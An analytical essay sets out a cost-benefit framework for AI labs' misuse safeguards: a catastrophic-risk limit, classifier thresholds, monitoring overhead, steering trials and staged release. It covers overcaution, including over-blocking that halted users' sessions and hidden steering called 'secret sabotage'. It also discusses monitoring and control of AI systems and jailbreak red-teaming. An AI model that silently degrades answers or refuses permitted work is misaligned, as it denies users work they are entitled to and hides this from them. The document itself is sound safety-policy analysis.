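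2. Once the model is within the limit, add a safeguard if the extra harm it prevents is worth the extra cost. Turn it down only if the cost is out of proportion to the benefit.
3. Demand more evidence for safeguards that cost more or are harder to undo.
4. Set each classifier's threshold by comparing the loss from a miss with the loss from a false alarm.
5. Introduce safeguards in stages, keep measuring, set a date for reviewing the decision, and publish the reasoning.

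### A limit on catastrophic risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model with Critical capability to pass the "sufficiently minimize" test during development as well as before deployment. A minimum of this kind is the right structure, but without a number, nobody could show that a lab had failed to meet it. The example lab might decide that its models may add at most a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people or more. HSE, the British safety regulator, suggests the same limit for an industrial accident that kills at least 50. There is a case for a stricter limit on the attack, since 10,000 deaths is 200 times as many.

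Cost should stay out of this step mainly because estimates of catastrophic risk are so weak. If a lab may weigh risk against revenue, it can nearly always find a probability low enough to justify a launch. Under a fixed limit, it can still understate the risk, but it can't also argue that revenue justifies whatever risk remains. A lab that can't meet the limit can keep serving last year's model, an option many other industries lack. OpenAI has shown that a lab can afford to wait. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called great cost.

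A limit set without considering the downsides of safeguards could itself cause harm if the safeguards slowed vaccine research. The lab should therefore subtract the deaths a safeguard causes from the deaths it prevents. At this step, it should not count inconvenience to researchers or its own lost sales.

No test can confirm a risk of 1 in 5,000, so the lab also needs conditions that outsiders can check. The safeguards should cover all of the model's traffic, including contractors and internal tools. Skilled outside red-teamers should spend an agreed number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak that preserves the model's abilities. No single bug or mistaken setting should remove all the protection. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has a similar protection for its own research, a system called Control Room that stops the output of frontier research models if the system itself becomes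 unavailable. A lab that did the same with customers would lose money whenever a classifier crashed. Stopping for an hour would idle about $1.1 million of the example lab's computing, though the lab could send traffic to a weaker model instead.

The limit applies only where a model provides uplift, so a lab is exempt if another lab's model already provides the same help. Two careless labs could therefore each use the other as an excuse. OpenAI's clause on competitors partly guards against this by also requiring the company to share information to validate that its safeguards are stronger than the other developer's, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The exemption should also expire, because it has no basis once the other lab fixes its model. A lab that uses it should run the dangerous tasks on the other model, publish the comparison, and repeat it every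 few months.

### Spending more once the model is within the limit

Once a model is within the limit, the lab can use break-even analysis, but it should lean towards safety because it pays for the safeguard and makes the estimates, while outsiders bear most of the harm. A reasonable margin is a factor of two. The lab would deploy any safeguard that costs less than $13 million per expected death averted, and would need a good written reason to reject one that costs between $13 million and $26 million. It could reject anything that costs more. The $26 million threshold is a little below the $29 million that the British approach reaches for the highest risks to the public.

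Labs have to compare sets of safeguards because the value of each safeguard depends on which others are running. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. It follows that the last unit of usefulness given up for each safeguard should prevent about the same amount of harm. Otherwise, the lab could prevent more harm for the same total loss of usefulness by relying more on some safeguards and less on others.

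Suppose the example lab can spend money in steps of $25 million on a more sensitive classifier or on staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

| Step of $25 million | Expected deaths prevented by the classifier | Expected deaths prevented by account review |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Spending $100 million on the classifier alone would prevent 10.5 expected deaths, while splitting it equally would prevent 15. The best next step is a third one on the classifier, at $25 million per death prevented, and the lab should probably take it. Any step after that would cost at least $50 million per death prevented, so the lab can stop there.

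Redwood Research warns that the model fits only some developers. A company that acts under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will choose whatever satisfies them, which may not reduce risk the most. The classifier that Anthropic built after the Amazon report is an example. A lab that runs a safeguard to satisfy a government should record that as the reason, so that nobody later keeps it and cuts a more useful one.

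### More evidence for costly or hidden safeguards

Suppose a probe adds 1% to the computing bill and staff can switch it off in minutes. External red-teaming and a few weeks of running it in the background on real traffic are enough to justify deploying it, because the lab would lose only a few million dollars if it turned out to be useless.

Monitoring on the scale OpenAI now uses needs more evidence to justify it. OpenAI's activation classifiers check every token its models write in the monitored work, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI puts the overhead at about 20% of the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot with the type of work. If the example lab monitored all its traffic, a 20% overhead would cost $2 billion a year. Before making such a system permanent, the lab should replay past incidents to find out how many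 a version at a quarter of the cost would have missed. The lab can switch the system on before it has the results. After a serious incident, it makes sense to start with too much monitoring and cut back as evidence comes in.

Some safeguards are hard to undo because they are part of the model's weights, and others because nobody notices their mistakes, with steering the clearest example of the second kind. Before running a trial of steering, a lab should write down the largest share of ordinary answers it is willing to make worse. It should deploy steering only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the share made worse is below that limit.

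Users should also know when steering is on. Ready, who runs a small travel company and trains its AI components, described the problem in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). When Claude gives bad advice on this work, Ready cannot tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem had no solution or a hidden policy had taken effect. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called Anthropic's hidden safeguards "secret sabotage".

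### Where to set a classifier's threshold

Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful. Blocking it avoids an expected loss of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. It also causes an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. The lab should block when the loss it avoids is larger:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a false alarm costs a user 10 cents, and each harmful exchange that gets through has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that does $130 billion of harm. A miss then costs $130,000 on average. The lab should block a request if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 0.1 divided by 130,000.1, or about 8 in 10 million, even though a request at that threshold is almost certainly harmless.

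| Situation | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Block if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, ordinary user | 10 cents | $130,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Fallback to a weaker model | 1 cent | $130,000 | 1 in 13 million |
| Refusal, professional researcher | $10 | $130,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Agent stopped during a long task | $50 | $130,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Refusal, ordinary user, lower risk | 10 cents | $6,500 | 1 in 65,000 |

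The $6,500 comes from checking how often attacks would happen if the lab's risk estimate for each harmful exchange were right, which a lab should always do. The example lab handles about 200,000 harmful exchanges a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing the attack, there would be an attack every five years. Even an average exchange, with a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, would be above the threshold for blocking, so the lab should block everything it can't positively clear. A lab that believes the risk is this high should not release the model. If it instead puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1.3 billion a year, or $6,500 for each harmful exchange.

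A lab needs to convert a classifier's score into the actual probability of harm before comparing it with these thresholds. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives an exchange a score of 90%, the evidence multiplies the odds of harm by nine. If only one exchange in a million is harmful, the chance that this one is harmful is about 1 in 110,000. The lab should block this exchange if a miss costs $130,000 and allow it if a miss costs $6,500.

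Nobody can measure probabilities this small for a single exchange, but the lab can lower the threshold gradually and count how many more false alarms it gets for each additional catch. At $6,500 per miss, it should stop when the next catch would bring more than about 65,000 false alarms. It has to count only the flags added at each step, because the ratio of false alarms to catches is much lower across all flags than among the last few added.

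Switching to a weaker model lowers the threshold because false alarms are less disruptive, but the weaker model also has to withhold the dangerous help. If it gives an attacker half as much help as the stronger model, switching prevents only half the harm, and the threshold doubles.

Vetting users changes both the probability of misuse and how much harm a wrong decision does. Suppose a request from an ordinary user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a harmful exchange, and vetting makes misuse 100 times less likely. The chance is then about 1 in 100,000 when a vetted researcher sends the same request. That is below the threshold for blocking a researcher, 1 in 13,000, so the lab should answer. But a trained biologist who did intend harm could do more with the answer. If a missed case does ten times as much harm in this group, the threshold falls to 1 in 130,000 and the lab should block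 the request. For the most dangerous requests, the lab therefore has to know what the work is for and whether somebody else could be using the account, as well as the person's profession.

Labs have started to build such programmes. Axios reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline in June 2026 for wider vetted access to Mythos 5. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to some of its models with more permissive biology safeguards.

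The same reasoning applies to decisions that people make. When OpenAI's monitoring of its own research raises an alert of the highest priority, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default is right when a missed break-in would do far more harm than losing a few hours to an unnecessary pause.

### Stages, review dates and publication

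A new classifier should run in the background first, as Anthropic's did for a month, and then block requests on a small share of traffic. One percent of the example lab's daily traffic is about 5.5 million exchanges. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the classifier would flag about 2,700 of them, enough for staff to see what kinds of legitimate work it interrupts.

This procedure doesn't suit a dangerous new model, because 99% of the traffic would have no protection during the trial. The lab should instead release such a model in stages and keep the safeguards on for everyone who has it. OpenAI now moves its models from research to employees to the public, and the models and their safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move.

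Labs need to keep measuring after launch because the results can change their estimate of the risk. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods missed, and Zhang and colleagues also used it to improve the company's other classifiers. A lab that had fixed its thresholds in May would have underestimated misuse.

Every decision should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Three months is reasonable, with an earlier review if the lab changes the model, a competitor releases a comparable one, or red-teamers find a serious jailbreak. Without an expiry date, safeguards tend to stay because removing one looks reckless. The classifier that Anthropic built in June is a good candidate for review because of its extra false alarms.

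OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report is a sound starting point for what to publish. It lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, evidence that they work, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. A published version should add the amount of computing the safeguards use, the false-positive rate, the estimated loss to blocked users and the alternatives that the lab rejected. The lab can leave out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. But a lab can publish the additional information listed here without first reaching that level of rigor.

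### The probe cascade against biological misuse

Without the cascade, the advisers' earlier ranges for attacks that kill 10,000 people and attacks that kill a million add up to a yearly risk of between 1 in 910 and 1 in 91. The advisers expect the cascade to prevent a fifth of these attacks.

The lab should run the cascade. It needs to prevent about 12 expected deaths a year to break even, and it prevents 22 even at the bottom of the advisers' range. If each false alarm cost $10 instead of 10 cents, it would need to prevent 88, which is more than it prevents at the bottom of the range. The lab should still run it in that case, because it would be one of the least costly ways to get closer to meeting the catastrophe limit.

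However, the cascade still leaves a yearly risk of between 1 in 1,140 and 1 in 114, far above the limit of 1 in 5,000. To meet the limit, the cascade and the additional safeguards together would have to prevent between 82% and 98% of the attacks. The obvious addition is to send every biology question from unvetted users to a weaker model. If 0.1% of exchanges concern biology, this affects 200 million exchanges a year, which costs users $20 million if the loss per exchange is 10 cents, or $2 billion if it is $10.

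Anthropic did roughly this when it launched Fable 5, and the cost was probably more than 10 cents. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Still, the fallback costs much less than withholding the model from everybody.

This decision depends on the share of attackers whom the safeguards stop for good. If the risk is at the low end, the lab can release the model provided the cascade, the fallback and account bans together stop 85% of attacks. If the risk is at the high end, they would need to stop 98%, and evidence for such a figure is hard to imagine. If the lab's advisers couldn't rule out the high end, it would have to remove the dangerous abilities from the public version or limit the model to vetted customers.

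### The 2025-style classifiers as an alternative

The older design costs the example lab $2.34 billion a year more than the cascade. The lab would normally pay at most $26 million to prevent one expected death, so the older design would have to prevent 90 more expected deaths a year than the cascade to justify the extra cost.

At the bottom of the advisers' range, attacks would cause 110 expected deaths a year without the cascade and 88 with it, so the older design could not prevent 90 more deaths than the cascade even if it stopped every attack. At the top of the range, attacks would cause 1,100 expected deaths a year without the cascade. To prevent 90 more deaths than the cascade, which stops 20% of attacks, the older design would have to stop about 28%.

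Cunningham and colleagues give no reason to expect that, although their counts of vulnerabilities are small. The lab should choose the cascade. The choice here depends on which design is more robust, and a lab could learn more about that by having the same red-teamers attack both designs on the same model, with the same questions and rewards.

The answer would have been different in early 2025, before the cascade existed, because the alternative to the older design was no classifier. If the older design also stopped a fifth of attacks, it would have prevented 220 expected deaths at the top of the range, more than the 192 it needed to break even. It would also have been required if no other set of safeguards could meet the limit at lower cost.

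### Always-on steering for users in distress

Harmful replies to distressed users are frequent enough to count, so the catastrophe limit doesn't apply and the decision depends on costs and benefits. The figures here are invented. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 comes from a user in serious distress and 1% of the replies to these users are harmful, for a total of 200,000 harmful replies a year. Steering prevents 60% of them, or 120,000. Of those, one in 100 would have prolonged a depression, at a cost of $54,000 each, and one in 100,000 would have contributed to a death. Preventing these harms is worth about $80 million a year.

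The lab could instead steer only when a probe detects distress. If the probe catches 90% of cases, the benefit falls to $72 million. Suppose the probe also triggers on one ordinary exchange in 1,000 and steering spoils 0.5% of those answers. Steering would then spoil a million answers a year, costing users $100,000.

Steering everything is therefore worth only $8 million more than steering selectively. If it spoils 0.5% of all answers, users lose $100 million, which is far out of proportion to that benefit. If it spoils 0.05%, they lose $10 million, which the lab should probably accept. The margin of two allows losses of up to twice the benefit, so the lab should set a limit of $16 million, or 0.08% of answers, and write it down before the trial.

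The decision in this case depends on the share of ordinary answers that steering spoils, which the lab can measure. Suppose users complain about 5% of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.08 percentage points, the lab needs about 1.2 million answers with steering and as many without. If users notice only a quarter of the spoiled answers, it needs about 19 million of each. The example lab handles 550 million exchanges a day, so it can easily collect even the larger sample, though the trial should run for weeks to cover different languages and kinds of work.

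The lab first has to establish that steering helps distressed users at all. The best published evidence comes from simulated conversations, and the estimated 60% reduction in harmful replies comes from tests on jailbreaks. Grading about 3,000 replies with steering and 3,000 without would be enough to detect a reduction of that size, from 1% to 0.4%. The lab should therefore start with selective steering on a random half of the conversations in which the probe detects distress, and leave all other replies unchanged until it has both results.

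### Objections

Critics can fairly say that most of these numbers are guesses, and that multiplying guesses produces false precision. The calculations are still useful when the answer holds across the whole range of guesses, as it does for running the cascade at 10 cents per false alarm. They also expose contradictions. A lab that put the cost of a miss at $130,000 would be assuming an attack every five years, and would discover this only by writing the numbers down. The objection is much harder to answer for the catastrophe limit. Two honest teams could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a model meets the limit, so the conditions that outsiders can check matter more than the number.

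Commercial bias is a more serious problem. People responsible for revenue should not also set the limit or choose the assumptions behind it. Even an outside regulator might not fix this. Redwood Research expects AI companies to impose yearly takeover risks of around 10% or 20%, so if a company's assessment showed that it met a regulator's limit, it would almost surely conclude that the assessment was wrong. Redwood prefers safety techniques that outsiders can evaluate even when the company isn't sincerely trying to make them work. For the same reason, if two safeguards cost about the same, the lab should pick the one that an outside tester can attack directly. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements, as well as California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. These would help more than any promise a lab could make to be objective.

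Labs often exaggerate the risk that the computing costs of safeguards will lose them customers to less careful competitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* brought the overhead down to about 1%, and even checks that use a lot of compute are practical if they are rare. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* points out that using 100 times as much compute on 0.1% of actions adds only about 10% to the total. For this to work, the first stage of a cascade has to find the right 0.1%.

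Withholding a model is different because a competitor can take the whole market in the meantime. OpenAI, which proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), argues that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Shared rules are the best answer, but a lab shouldn't wait for them. Most of the five steps take few resources, and the one that takes many applies only to models that could help cause a catastrophe.

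Users can also leave for less guarded models. If attackers do this, the safeguard prevents less harm, so the lab should lower its estimate of the harm a miss adds. A safeguard that drives away distressed users can increase the harm they face. Suppose it cuts harmful replies from 1% to 0.4%, but some users find the new replies cold and move to a companion app where 5% of replies are harmful. If more than about 13% of users leave, the group as a whole gets more harmful replies than before. The lab can't see replies on the other app, so its trial should track which users stop coming back, which it can see, as well as the quality of its own replies.
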